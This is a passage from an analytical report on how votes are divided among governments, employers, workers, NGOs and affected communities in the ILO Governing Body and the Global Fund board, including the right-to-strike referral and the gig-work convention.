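The ILO's Governing Body has 56 voting members: 28 for governments, 14 for employers and 14 for workers. The founders divided the original 24 seats in the same proportions. With everyone present, a simple majority is 29, so governments are one vote short, as are employers and workers combined. Either side, if united, can reach a majority by winning over one member of the other.

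A few Governing Body decisions need more than a simple majority. When Boockmann described the procedure in 2000, the Governing Body could approve a new item for the Conference's agenda at the first session that discussed it only if the members were unanimous, so one objector could force a delay. Sending a proposed convention through one round of Conference discussion instead of the usual two required three-fifths of the votes, or 34 at full attendance. Sixteen members can also demand a special meeting, so either non-state group needs only two allies to call one.

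Boockmann found that members made almost all decisions by consensus rather than by vote. *Who Decides?* (Louis, 2019), which drew on interviews with delegates, found much the same, with the election of the Director-General as the main exception. The division of votes may still affect the bargaining, because a government group that cannot win a vote by itself has a reason to look for agreement before anyone calls one.

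### How employers and workers choose their members

Every three years, the workers' delegates at the Conference elect the 14 worker members of the Governing Body, and the employers' delegates elect the 14 employer members. Governments do not choose any of these 28 members. African Shapers' *African women elected to ILO Governing Body* describes the June 2024 election, in which governments, employers and workers voted by secret ballot in three separate colleges. A worker member therefore represents workers everywhere. Each country has one workers' delegate, so the delegates from Barbados and China have an equal say.

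The government seats follow economic power more closely. Ten of the 28 on the Governing Body belong to the states "of chief industrial importance": the United States, China, Japan, India, Russia, Brazil, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. The other governments elect the remaining 18. The list last changed in 1983. In spring 2026 the Governing Body agreed to review it and scheduled a decision for November. The 1986 changes would abolish the reserved seats, as African governments in particular have wanted.

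Because employers and workers each elect their own representatives, a person's influence has sometimes not depended on their country's power. Louis gives the example of Roy Trotman, a union leader from Barbados who chaired the workers' group from 2002 to 2011. Russia and China had permanent government seats for decades before anyone from either country won even a deputy's place in the non-government groups. The 66 deputies take part without a vote. In the 2017 election, a Chinese worker became a full member, while the Russian worker and the employers from both countries remained deputies.

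Letting each group choose freely produced an unbalanced board in 1919. Butler recalled that the workers' group rejected nationality as a basis for selection, then picked five Europeans and a Canadian. The employers picked six Europeans. With the governments included, 20 of the first 24 members were European. Delegates from other continents were furious, and the Conference passed a motion of disapproval by 44 votes to 39, with most of the workers' delegates abstaining. A 1922 constitutional amendment reserved seats for countries outside Europe, but it took effect only in 1934.

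Today the vote is usually a formality, according to Louis. The International Trade Union Confederation settles the workers' names beforehand, and the International Organisation of Employers settles the employers' names. Most members serve at least two terms, and one Mexican trade unionist stayed from 1954 to 1999. Long service helps them master the procedures and get to know the staff, which many delegates see as one reason the non-government groups negotiate better than governments, whose representatives change more often. Long service also makes it hard for outsiders to get in. The Communists asked for proportional elections, as did the Christian unions, a minority in the world movement, but neither got them.

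### What the votes do not reach

A vote in the Conference does not bind any country to a convention. When the ILO was founded, the French and Italians wanted to require states to ratify whatever the Conference adopted, subject to an appeal to the League of Nations. Most of the founding commission expected that many states would then leave or refuse to join. The United States raised a further difficulty, because its 48 states were responsible for most labour law and the federal government could not promise what they would do.

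Under the compromise, which still applies, each government must put a new convention before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year. If that authority rejects the convention, the country only has to report from time to time on its law and practice in the area. Boockmann calculated that a country had about a 25% chance of ratifying a given convention within 25 years of its adoption. By July 1999, the ILO had adopted 182 conventions, and the average member had ratified 38.

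Governments probably found it easier to share voting power with employers and workers because a government that was outvoted in Geneva could still refuse to ratify the convention. Most decisions by an AI advisor's board would not need ratification. If the board voted that the advisor should refuse a type of question, the decision would take effect at once, so governments might be much less willing to let a union or an NGO cast the deciding vote.

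A blocking minority also has limited power. If employers and workers keep a convention from reaching two-thirds of the vote, the ILO does not adopt it, but governments that want it can still adopt it among themselves.

Governments also kept more control over some decisions. The Conference can admit a state from outside the United Nations only with the votes of two-thirds of all delegates and two-thirds of the government delegates who vote. The Constitution provides for a committee of government representatives to approve the budget and decide how to divide the cost. Amendments to the Constitution need a two-thirds vote of the Conference and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including five of the ten major industrial powers. Six of those ten can therefore block any reform of the voting rules even if every employer and worker supports it.

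Non-state groups other than employers and unions have no vote anywhere in the ILO, and the Constitution allows only for consultation with them. Even IndustriALL, a global federation of trade unions, attends the Conference as an observer, because the workers' votes belong to delegates from each country. Cooperatives complained as early as 1919 that the system left them out. Observers can still persuade people who can vote. Louis found that NGOs appeared to have considerably influenced conventions about child labour and domestic work. In the talks on domestic work, however, the voting members limited the NGOs' speaking time and reprimanded them for booing and applauding amendments.

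Governments have been divided over proposals to extend tripartism to NGOs. Employers and unions have both generally opposed them. They argue that NGOs are not representative, and they worry that the change would weaken collective bargaining, on which their own position rests.

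## How do NGOs and affected communities vote on the Global Fund's board?

NGOs cast two of the twenty votes on the board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, whereas they have no vote in the ILO. People living with the diseases cast one more. The Fund pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries, and the Global Fund's *Fifty-fourth Board Meeting* (2026) records $10.78 billion for allocation in 2026–2028. The three members cannot pass a motion without governments, but they can block one with the support of a single developing-country member.

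### Two groups of ten votes

The Global Fund is a non-profit foundation under Swiss law. Its bylaws (2022) divide the votes equally between donors and those who carry out the programmes. Each voting member has one vote, however much its constituency pays.

| Part of the board | Who sits there | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Donor group | Eight donor seats, one seat for companies, one for private foundations | 10 |
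| Implementer group | Seven developing-country seats, one for NGOs from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, one for people living with the diseases | 10 |
| Members without a vote | Chair, Vice-Chair, Executive Director, World Health Organization (WHO), UNAIDS, World Bank, partner organisations, smaller public donors | 0 |

NGOs from rich countries vote in the implementer group, with the countries that receive the money rather than with their own governments. A patients' network can also have a vote on the board, while WHO can speak but not vote, which reverses the usual order at the United Nations.

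Most government seats represent several countries. For example, Canada, Switzerland and Australia share one. Two seats represent 46 African countries, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026).

The person in a developing-country seat doesn't have to work for a government either. In late 2026, the Global Fund's *Board* page listed ministers or senior health ministry officials from South Africa, Nigeria and the Maldives in three of the seven seats. The other four members were a manager at the health organisation Management Sciences for Health, a hospital doctor in Tunisia, an independent consultant, and a health programme manager at Wan Smolbag Theatre. They represent regional groups of countries, but the distinction between state and non-state members is less clear than the seat names suggest.

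The Global Fund's *Board Leadership Term* shows that the latest amendment listed in the bylaws, dated 12 May 2022, changed the terms of the board's leaders. It did not change the seats. A paper the Global Fund (2026) prepared for its February board meeting gives the same two groups and voting threshold, and the board still had twenty voting and eight non-voting members at the end of the year.

### How the communities delegation gained its vote

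The Communities delegation, which represents people living with the diseases, could at first speak but not vote (Rivers, *Global Fund Board Meets Next Week*, 2004). In October 2003 the board asked a committee how the delegation could get a vote "without affecting the existing voting mechanism" (Global Fund, *Sixth Board Meeting*, 2003).

That condition was hard to meet because the board had eighteen votes, nine in each group, and one more would make the groups unequal. But more and more board members were unhappy that the people with the most at stake could not vote, according to *Board Decisions Regarding Governance* (Rivers, 2004). Members discussed two solutions in the corridors at the March 2004 meeting.

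One proposal would have given the delegation a vote and added a donor seat to balance it. The other would have divided the board into three groups of seven: donor governments, recipient governments and civil society. The civil society group would have included companies and foundations as well as NGOs and communities, with two seats still to fill. A motion would have needed four votes from each group, so four civil society members could have blocked any motion without support from any government.

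At the same meeting the board elected its first Vice-Chair from an NGO, Hélène Rossert, who ran the French AIDS organisation AIDES. Her only rival, India's health minister Sushma Swaraj, withdrew just before the vote. Some governments had favoured Swaraj because they thought it was India's turn. Rossert's supporters replied that taking turns was a habit of UN bodies and that the Fund was a new type of organisation. Rossert said that civil society had "sought an equal seat at the table with governments" since the Fund began.

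The board chose the more cautious solution. On 30 June 2004 it gave the Communities delegation a vote, effective immediately, and said it intended to add a donor seat once new donors brought in enough money. The decision, published as the Global Fund's *Voting Rights for Communities* (2004), left the implementer group with ten votes and the donor group with nine. The donors had their tenth vote by November 2011.

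The donors lost little, because each group votes separately and a tenth implementer vote did not make it easier to overrule them. The governments that received grants lost more. If the two-thirds threshold was already in force, a motion had needed six of the implementer group's nine votes, so the seven governments could carry the group even if one of them dissented, and the two NGOs needed two governments to join them to block a motion. After June 2004, a motion needed seven of ten votes, so the governments could carry the group alone only if they were unanimous, and the three non-state seats needed just one government to join them to block.

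Twenty-two years later, Javier Hourcade Bellocq, a former holder of the Communities seat, became the board's Vice-Chair. He learned in 1988 that he had HIV, and the Communities Delegation (2022) named him its board member in January 2022. He had also worked in the Latin American and Caribbean constituency and chaired the Global Network of People Living with HIV. On 2 June 2026 the board chose him and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, as its next leaders (Global Fund, 2026). They took over at the meeting of 28–30 October.

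As Vice-Chair, Hourcade Bellocq has no vote and must act in a personal capacity rather than for his old constituency. His influence comes from helping to run the meetings and from making urgent decisions with the Chair between them, although the Chair decides if they disagree.

### What the three seats can stop

The board must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, any voting member may call for a vote, and the motion then needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When all members attend, that is seven of the ten votes in each group, so four members of either group can block a decision.

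The three NGO and community seats are one vote short of the four needed to block a motion. The seven developing-country members can outvote them, but only if all seven agree. To pass their own proposal, the three would need the votes of four of those seven members and seven of the ten members of the donor group. The company and foundation seats are weaker because together they need two donors' votes to block a motion.

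If two developing-country seats were empty, the motion would need six votes from the eight members present, so the three could block it by themselves. This would rarely happen, since each member may send an alternate.

Abstentions also work differently than in the ILO, which leaves them out of the count. The Global Fund's bylaws require two-thirds of the members present, including those who abstain. A health minister who agreed with the NGOs but did not want to oppose a major donor openly could therefore abstain, with the same effect as a fourth vote against.

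The bylaws also let the board decide without a meeting or a show of hands, on a "no-objection" basis. A motion passes unless four members of one group object. The three seats again need one ally to block a motion, but here the ally must object, because a member who receives proper notice and stays silent counts as having taken part. In 2011 the Fund used this method to continue funding for existing grants.

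The rule is less favourable to the three seats when the motion is to refuse money, because such a motion passes unless four members of each group object. To stop the refusal, the three would need one developing-country member and four members of the donor group to object with them.

Choosing an Executive Director, who runs the Fund's staff, follows another procedure. Members rank the finalists in secret ballots, with five points for a first choice, three for a second and one for a third, and drop the weakest candidate after each round. The last candidate then needs the usual two-thirds in both groups. If the vote fails, the board lowers the threshold in three steps:

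1. two-thirds of the whole board, or 14 votes, with at least six from each group;
2. 14 votes, from either group;
3. 11 votes, from either group.

At the third step, the three NGO and community seats and the eight donor seats could appoint a director whom all seven developing-country members opposed. A united donor group could also appoint a director without the three, since it would need only one vote from the other group. The balance between the groups matters here in a way it does not for ordinary motions. In hindsight, this better justifies the board's 2004 plan for a balancing donor seat. The board approved these rules in 2016 and 2017, and they were still in force for its 2026 search. The Global Fund (2026) announced the appointment of Mark Dybul on 28 October.

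Secret ballots protect a delegate from pressure by a donor or a government. They also prevent NGOs and patients' groups from checking how the delegate voted on their behalf.

The three seats for NGOs and affected communities are less secure than those of employers and workers in the ILO, whose constitution changes only after two-thirds of member states ratify an amendment. The Global Fund's board can amend its bylaws at any time if a Swiss supervisory authority approves. Seven developing-country members and seven members of the donor group would be enough votes to abolish all three seats.

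### How often would the three seats decide?

Voters' power can be compared by how often each would change the result by switching sides. Suppose the three seats always vote together, each of the seven developing-country seats acts as one government, and each of those governments votes by coin toss. The governments can then vote in 128 equally likely ways.

| Governments in favour | Ways this can happen | If the three seats vote yes | If the three seats vote no |
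|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 64 | Group rejects the motion | Group rejects the motion |
| 4 to 6 | 63 | Group approves it | Group rejects it |
| 7 | 1 | Group approves it | Group approves it |

The three seats decide the group's result in 63 cases out of 128, or 49%.

The chance that a single government is decisive can be calculated by assuming that the three seats decide their joint vote with one coin toss. If they vote yes, the government is decisive when exactly three of the other six governments also vote yes, in 20 of 64 cases. If they vote no, it is decisive only when all six others vote yes, in one of 64 cases. The government's average chance of being decisive is therefore 21 in 128, or 16%.

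The three seats together are therefore three times as likely as one government to decide the result, which matches their three votes to its one. By the same method, and assuming the same threshold, the two NGO seats would have had a 56 in 128 chance of deciding the result before June 2004. On this measure, the communities' vote raised the non-state seats' chance only from 44% to 49%.

A motion also has to pass in the donor group. If its ten members also voted by coin toss, at least seven would vote yes in about 17% of cases. So the three seats would decide whether the motion passes in only about 8% of cases, even though they would decide the implementer group's result in nearly half.

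These numbers reflect the voting rules better than how the board actually votes, because the calculation treats each government's vote as a coin toss. In practice, governments with similar interests tend to vote alike. The three seats would never decide the outcome if all seven governments always agreed, but they would decide it whenever the governments split four to three. The calculation also assumes that the three seats vote together, which they don't have to do.

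Seeking consensus weakens the calculation further, because it changes motions before the vote. The operating procedures of the Global Fund (2011) directed the Chair to encourage amendments that met both sides' concerns, and suggested small working groups to negotiate the wording. The Chair could also test opinion with an informal show of hands, or postpone a close decision until the next meeting. A motion that reaches a vote after these steps is unlikely to split the governments four to three.

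Consensus does not always mean that everyone agrees. *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026) reports, citing well-placed sources, that in February 2026 the board approved a list of priorities for extra funding without the support of the United States. A single donor, even the United States, is three votes short of a blocking minority. In negotiations, other delegations have reason to listen to the three NGO and community delegations if they think a fourth member might join them in blocking a decision. Whether one would depends on the subject.

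### Preparing a position

The three delegations do much of their work before the board meets. A guide from the Global Fund Advocates Network (GFAN, 2025) describes the routine. The board's committees discuss the main issues about six to eight weeks before the meeting. The delegations then receive 20 to 30 papers and presentations and consult their wider constituencies. The public cannot read the papers until after the meeting, so most NGOs and patients' groups depend on their delegation to tell them what the board will consider.

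The Communities delegation and the two NGO delegations meet separately and jointly, online and then in person, to decide what to raise. They sometimes agree on a common position. They then seek support from donors, implementing governments, foundations and companies. These talks can clear up a misunderstanding or produce an amendment that the others will accept. In the last days before the board meeting, every delegation circulates a short statement of its views so the others can see where disagreement is likely.

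Delegations can influence a decision earlier, in the board's committees. In 2025 the Communities delegation had members on the strategy committee and the ethics and governance committee. Developed-country NGOs had one on the strategy committee, and developing-country NGOs had one on the audit and finance committee. Under the 2011 procedures, the board was to make as few changes as possible to what a committee had prepared. A delegation that wanted an amendment had to send it to the committee's chair, normally 48 hours ahead. If the chair refused it, the delegation could still raise it with the full board, but was expected to have significant support from other members.

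The same procedures limited a delegation to about ten people, with no more than five of them in the room at once. Only one could speak on each item, usually for no more than five minutes.

NGO staff can also work through a government's delegation. The French delegation in 2025 included Audrey Giret of Sidaction, an AIDS organisation.

### Two meetings, as one delegation reported them

Nine members of the delegation for NGOs from developing countries went to the November 2024 board meeting in Lilongwe, Malawi. They met local NGOs there to discuss funding and the national committees that oversee the Fund's grants. They also joined the other two delegations in issuing a written statement on those committees.

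The Developing Country NGO Delegation published *Key Outcomes from the 52nd Global Fund Board Meeting* (2024) twelve days after the meeting ended, for people who had not attended. For each major policy, it gives the background, the change the board made and the points the delegation raised, so readers can compare what the delegation asked for with what the board adopted.

The hardest decision was how to divide money between countries and diseases. The new formula directs more money to poorer countries and, once basic HIV needs are covered, to tuberculosis and malaria. The delegation called the debate divisive and asked the board not to set people with different diseases against each other. It warned that Eastern Europe, Central Asia and Latin America would lose heavily, and asked for direct funding for local groups there. But the board approved the package unanimously, so the delegation did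 not vote against it.

The same decision exposed a problem with the Communities seat, which has one vote for people affected by all three diseases. When money moves from HIV to malaria, some of the people the seat represents gain and others lose. The delegate can explain both sides but cannot split the vote.

In May 2025 the board faced a sudden shortage of donor money and discussed cuts to grants already under way. Its only substantive decision was on the terms of reference of the expert panel that reviews funding requests. Most of the Developing Country NGO Delegation's report therefore covers requests to the Secretariat, the Fund's staff, which did not involve a vote. The delegation wanted civil society to help choose the cuts in each country. It also wanted the Fund to tell governments that a slowdown did not permit them to drop local groups.

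At the end of the meeting, the Secretariat promised clearer messages to the national committees and more openness. It also said it would explore extra support for committees that involved communities poorly, and consider closer monitoring. The report describes these promises in enough detail for NGOs to ask later whether the staff kept them. However, it does not name the "many delegations" that it says agreed, or any that disagreed.

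The Communities delegation sent the board a paper on direct funding before the May meeting and issued an alert in English, Spanish and Russian as the meeting closed. GFAN, an ally of the delegations, planned a call on 21 May at which all three would brief its members.

This work takes people and money, and both are getting scarcer. In July 2026 the board discussed how to make its own governance cheaper and faster. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) reports that many constituencies warned against shrinking delegations or doing more business outside formal meetings before checking how these changes would affect members with few resources.

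Some developing-country constituencies also asked for a review of the board's composition, so that it would better reflect the countries most affected by the diseases. Adding two developing-country seats would address that concern but weaken the three non-state seats. The implementer group would then have twelve votes and need eight to approve a motion, so the three non-state members would need two governments to join them in blocking it, as the two NGO members did before 2004.

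## Do non-state votes change what is decided?

Workers and employers in the ILO can change the result of a vote only if they vote differently from their own governments. Otherwise each country casts four identical votes instead of two, and every motion passes or fails as it would have without them. Workers in particular do vote independently, but this does not always change the result. In one of the ILO's most bitter recent disputes, the independent votes cancelled out. Employers and workers have had more effect by forcing a decision onto the agenda and by settling the text of a treaty between themselves.

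### Voting with colleagues or with compatriots

Koenig-Archibugi's *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations* examines how individual delegates voted in 159 ILO votes between 1966 and 2006, to see whether delegates from the same country voted together more often than delegates from the same group. For example, if every worker and government delegate voted yes and every employer delegate voted no, each group would be united and every national delegation would be split.

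Worker delegates were very cohesive, and usually more so than national delegations. A British worker delegate's vote was therefore a better predictor of an Indian worker delegate's vote than of the British government's. Employers were more often divided. The workers' seats thus added a position that governments were not already expressing, while the case for the employers' seats is weaker on this evidence.

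National delegations from democracies split their votes more often than those from other countries, even after Koenig-Archibugi controlled for other political and economic differences. A likely reason is that unions and employers in a democracy can disagree with their government without fear. If so, non-state votes add least in countries whose governments are least accountable to their people.

### When opposing votes cancel out

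A group can vote independently of governments and still have no effect on the result. Employers and workers have equal numbers of votes, so if they vote as opposing blocs, their votes cancel out and governments decide any simple-majority vote. A convention needs two-thirds, so the same split makes adoption harder. The figures below assume that everyone attends and nobody abstains.

| How employers and workers vote | Government votes needed for a simple majority on the Governing Body (of 28) | Government votes needed to adopt a convention (of 374) |
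|---|---|---|
| They have no votes | 15 | 250 |
| On opposite sides | 15 | 312 |
| Both in favour | 1 | 125 |
| Both against | Motion fails | Motion fails |

If only governments voted, adopting a convention would take two-thirds of their votes. When employers and workers disagree, it takes about five-sixths of the government votes. Giving equal votes to two opposed groups therefore helps whichever group wants no new rule, usually the employers. The two groups have the most power when they agree, because they can then pass a convention with a third of the government votes.

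### Where the ILO does its voting

Final votes on conventions have rarely been close enough for any of this to matter. Boockmann counted the votes on the 67 conventions the Conference adopted from 1960 to 1997. Workers cast almost no votes against them, and governments cast very few, abstaining more often than they voted no. About a tenth of the employers' votes were against. The workers were therefore united partly because they were supporting texts that most other delegates supported too.

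No convention failed its final vote in those years. In the 1990s, the share of votes in favour fell from about 90% to 80%. Votes against rose to 5% because of two conventions that still passed, one on part-time work and the other on what insolvent employers owe their workers. The threat of a veto may have weakened some drafts before they reached the full Conference, but we cannot tell from the final counts how often this happened.

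Delegates fought harder in the committees that write the conventions. Boockmann found that 125 committees held 3,026 votes between 1960 and 1997, an average of 24 each. Nine committees held none, while a committee on hygiene in shops and offices held 105 in 1963. The full Conference then left most texts unchanged. In 74 discussions of committee reports from 1973 to 1997, it voted only 22 times on changes or other questions before the final vote.

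In 1983 the workers' group used a committee vote to turn a voluntary standard into a treaty. The committee's agenda called for a non-binding recommendation on vocational rehabilitation, but the workers proposed a convention instead. Their proposal failed on a show of hands. They then demanded a recorded vote and narrowly won it, which led to Convention No. 159.

Governments, employers and workers have equal weight in a committee. If the workers all voted yes and the employers all voted no, a narrow majority of governments decided the result. In that case, the workers' votes mattered less than their power to make the proposal and insist on a second count. If some employers voted yes or were absent, the workers' votes may have been decisive.

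In 1987, the Conference changed the rule so that a committee that receives only a draft recommendation needs two-thirds of its votes to propose a convention. If everyone votes and all the employers oppose a convention, the workers need every government's vote to propose one.

The possibility of a vote also affects negotiations that end without one. Boockmann quotes a South African employers' delegate who was vice-chair of the 1998 committee on child labour. The delegate said that deals in corridors and coffee shops often came before a vote or helped to build a majority, whereas consensus required people to hold back their positions until they had tried to include everyone. Delegates have a reason to compromise if they can be outvoted or if someone else needs their vote.

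Other influences limit what the non-state groups can achieve. According to Boockmann, about 80% of proposals for new standards came from the ILO's staff and about 20% from Governing Body members. A convention that unions favour may therefore exist because staff proposed it. Louis also attributes the organisation's decisions to the balance of power between states, the expertise of the staff and pressure from outside NGOs.

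### Eleven years of argument over the right to strike

Convention No. 87, which the ILO adopted in 1948, protects freedom of association. It guarantees workers' and employers' organisations the right to organise their activities but does not mention strikes. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*, 157 member countries have ratified it.

For decades, two of the ILO's supervisory bodies interpreted the convention as protecting strikes. The Committee of Experts is made up of independent legal experts, while the Committee on Freedom of Association has government, employer and worker members. Human rights courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa adopted the same interpretation.

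In 2012 the employers' group rejected the experts' interpretation, arguing that the drafters had never meant to include strikes and disputing the experts' authority to interpret conventions. American Review of International Arbitration's *International Labor Organization (ILO)* describes how the dispute disrupted that year's Conference and led to a long institutional crisis. La Hovary (2015) considered the crisis unresolved and warned that it could dramatically change the organisation's future.

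The employers did not need to win a vote to have this effect. As the Leiden Law Blog explains, their loud and frequent objections allowed them to say that the ILO was divided, which weakened an interpretation that had stood for sixty years. Supporters of the right to strike spent the next eleven years looking for an agreement inside the organisation.

In 2023 the workers' group asked the ILO's Governing Body to refer the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2023) reports that the employers tried to block the discussion. So the workers requested a special meeting on 9 August. The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023) reports that 36 governments supported them by September.

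At the special meeting on 10 November, 33 members voted to go to the Court, 21 voted against and 2 abstained (International Court of Justice, *Request for Advisory Opinion*, 2023). Nineteen governments voted with the 14 workers, according to Svenssonstiftelsen. The Geneva Observer's *Seized by the ILO, the International Court of Justice Will Rule* names the seven governments that sided with the employers: China, Russia, Eswatini, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Uganda. The other 14 votes against must have come from the employers, and both abstentions from governments.

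| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 19 | 7 | 2 |
| Workers | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Employers | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 21 | 2 |

Without the employers and workers, the motion would have passed by 19 votes to 7. The two groups' votes reduced the majority from 73% to 61% of the votes cast for or against, but did not change the outcome.

At a second special meeting the next day, the Governing Body also declined to back a rival proposal to put new strike rules on the 2024 Conference's agenda, Nigerian Tribune's *ILO refers dispute on right to strike to International Court of Justice* reports. The employers had wanted a protocol added to Convention No. 87 to regulate the right to strike. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the International Organisation of Employers condemned the referral as the result of "a forced vote neglecting all attempts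 to reach a consensus".

On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike (*Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, 2026). UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* explains the Court's reasoning that a strike can be one of the "activities" the convention allows workers' organisations to organise. Judge Peter Tomka disagreed, arguing that the convention protects the formation and internal running of organisations rather than particular forms of economic action. Judge Xue Hanqin accused the majority of human rights advocacy.

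The opinion isn't binding, and it doesn't settle who may strike or under what conditions. The Governing Body was due to consider its response in November 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the argument.

Governments might have gone to court even without the workers, because many of them already agreed with the workers in principle. Fietta's *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike* notes that the Court relied partly on a 2015 statement in which the ILO's government group recognised that the right to strike was linked to freedom of association and was necessary to protect workers' interests effectively.

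However, the Governing Body did not refer the question until eight years after that statement. The ILO had only once before asked an international court to interpret a convention, and it had never asked this one. Governments that sympathised with the workers seem to have preferred more talks to an open fight with the employers. The workers made them choose by filing the request and then calling the meeting.

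Subtracting the non-state votes from the result may also understate the workers' influence, because some of the 19 governments might have voted differently if unions had not lobbied them. Unions could have lobbied without a vote, but they could not have put the matter before the board without a right to call meetings or propose items. Because the ILO preferred consensus, the employers' seats let them hold up a settlement for more than a decade, although most governments disagreed with them.

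### A treaty on gig work

Employers and workers had more influence over a convention on platform work, such as driving or delivering food through an app. In June 2025 a Conference committee had to decide whether the new standard should be binding. A majority chose a binding convention with a supplementary recommendation on the committee's second day, according to the European Commission's *ILO adopts first-ever Convention on biological hazards* (2025).

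CICOPA's *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025), a report from an international organisation of cooperatives, puts the vote for a binding text at 1,480 to 1,064. These must be weighted committee votes, since the full Conference has only 748. The employers' group told the committee that the ILO should guide national laws, not legislate. If all the employers voted against the binding text and all the workers voted for it, governments supplied the whole margin of 416. The 58% majority would not have met the two-thirds rule that applies when a committee starts with only a draft recommendation.

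A year later, on 12 June 2026, the Conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* lists China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa among the governments that voted in favour. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India abstained.

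These totals do not separate employers from workers and governments, but they rule out united opposition from employers. If employers took part in proportion to their seats, they accounted for about 112 of the 450 votes and abstentions. At least four of the 44 votes against and abstentions came from governments, so at least 72 of these employers voted in favour. The non-state votes did not decide the result, except perhaps by helping to meet the quorum. Sixteen votes in favour would have been enough to pass the measure with eight against, and governments alone cast more than 16.

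The text had changed. On the day before the vote, the European Union complained on behalf of its member states and Norway that employers and workers had agreed the text between themselves (*ILC114*, 2026). The EU argued that governments had to ratify and implement the convention, and should not have received "an agreement from social partners as a fait accompli" ("social partners" is its term for employers' organisations and unions). It called the procedure unacceptable and asked the ILO not to treat it as a precedent.

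The committee rules made such a deal possible. Any two united groups can outvote the third in committee, so governments could not amend a text on which employers and workers agreed. Governments acting together could still have rejected the convention in the full Conference, but they would have had to give up a treaty that most of them wanted.

The EU's complaint is stronger evidence of influence than a union's account of its own success, because it comes from governments that supported the convention but disliked how little they had shaped it. It is also evidence that votes mattered, because an NGO with only the right to speak could have negotiated with the employers, but the two could not have held off amendments from governments.

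Both sides could point to gains. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Historic victory for platform workers* lists protections that apply whether or not a platform calls someone an employee. Workers can ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that harms them, and for a review involving a person if an algorithm suspends their account. Joyce (2026), who sat in the workers' group on the committee, adds in *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026* that the convention gives extra protection to migrant and refugee workers, who often cannot vote where they work.

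The convention does not include a presumption of employment, a rule that would treat platform workers as employees unless the company proved otherwise. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026), written for employers, notes that the convention also expressly recognises self-employment. Employers may have obtained these terms in exchange for accepting the other protections. But the EU welcomed the freedom to keep national systems of classification, so some governments probably wanted these terms too.

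The deal also meant that the committee did not finish the recommendation that was supposed to accompany the convention, and the EU asked the Governing Body to take it up.

Governments might have produced some treaty on platform work without the non-state votes, since several countries and the EU had already started to regulate it. The ITF credits the treaty to more than eight years of campaigning by unions, much of which did not depend on votes in Geneva. The non-state votes probably affected the wording the ILO adopted and the near-unanimous support for it more than they affected whether the ILO acted.

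### What NGOs asked for and got at the Global Fund

Influence is harder to see in the Global Fund's votes because the board tries to reach consensus first. One way to look for it is to compare what the Developing Country NGO Delegation requested in May 2025, when the board discussed cuts to grants, with what the board and staff did next.

After the delegation asked for civil society to help choose the cuts, the Fund's official communiqué called for "meaningful engagement with civil society, communities, ministers of health" and others. The delegation also wanted to know how the Fund defined "lifesaving" work, a definition that would determine which work escaped the cuts. The communiqué called for clear guidance to countries on that point. On 16 May the Fund sent countries an update about the process.

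The board was also changing the role of the expert panel that reviews funding requests, so that it would focus on larger grants and on countries preparing to manage without the Fund's money. The delegation called it non-negotiable that the panel keep tracking gender equality, human rights and the role of communities. The board approved the changes, but the delegation did not report any promise in return that this tracking would continue.

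Sympathetic donors and governments could explain the successes. The delegation itself reported that many other delegations wanted the same safeguards for the cuts, and some might have asked for them anyway. The delegation was also writing for the groups it represents, so it had reason to stress its achievements.

The delegation's experience six months earlier fits that explanation. It warned that some regions would lose heavily under the new funding formula, but the board adopted the formula unanimously. The delegation got its way when many others agreed with it, but not when helping one region would have taken money from another. Two meetings are too few to establish a pattern, but neither shows any sign that the NGOs' votes forced anyone to concede.

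When the UN set up UNAIDS, its programme on HIV, in the mid-1990s, it gave 22 governments votes on the board and gave five NGO delegates seats without votes. Those delegates could question the programme's staff, propose wording and embarrass a government in front of its peers. NGOs have votes at the Global Fund, but they used much the same methods there in May 2025. The promises they won from staff did not depend on a vote, so a delegation without votes might have won them too.

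A vote should matter more when NGOs oppose something other members want. On the UNAIDS board, governments can listen to the objection and go ahead. On the Global Fund's board, the three NGO and community members need only one ally to stop the motion, which gives other members a reason to negotiate. But differences between the two bodies could easily hide this effect. The Global Fund distributes billions of dollars, while UNAIDS mainly coordinates policy, and governments may fight harder over money.

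The Communities delegation comes closer to a fair test, because it sat on the Global Fund's board both with and without a vote. It could only speak until it won the right to vote in 2004, so persuasion was enough to change even the board's voting rules, at least when the donors gave up little of their own power.

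## By what right does an unelected organisation speak for other people?

Javier Hourcade Bellocq joined the Global Fund's board in 2022 to represent people living with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, most of whom had no part in choosing him. A minister from a democracy can point to an election as the basis for speaking for others, but a delegate from an NGO or a patients' network needs some other justification. That justification should be stronger if the delegate can vote as well as speak, because governments can ignore a bad speech, while a vote counts whether or not the person casting it has any right to act for others.

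### Authorisation and accountability

The usual starting point is *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who defined representing people as making them present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she separated several meanings of the word, including formal representation, which has two parts. Authorisation is the process that gives representatives their position, such as an election. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, for instance by voting her out.

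Both parts concern how someone holds a position and have little to do with how well she uses it. Pitkin therefore thought them incomplete, and added that a representative must act in people's interest and respond to what they want. An unelected delegate may meet this standard when an elected one does not, but the people she serves did not choose her and cannot stop her if she changes course.

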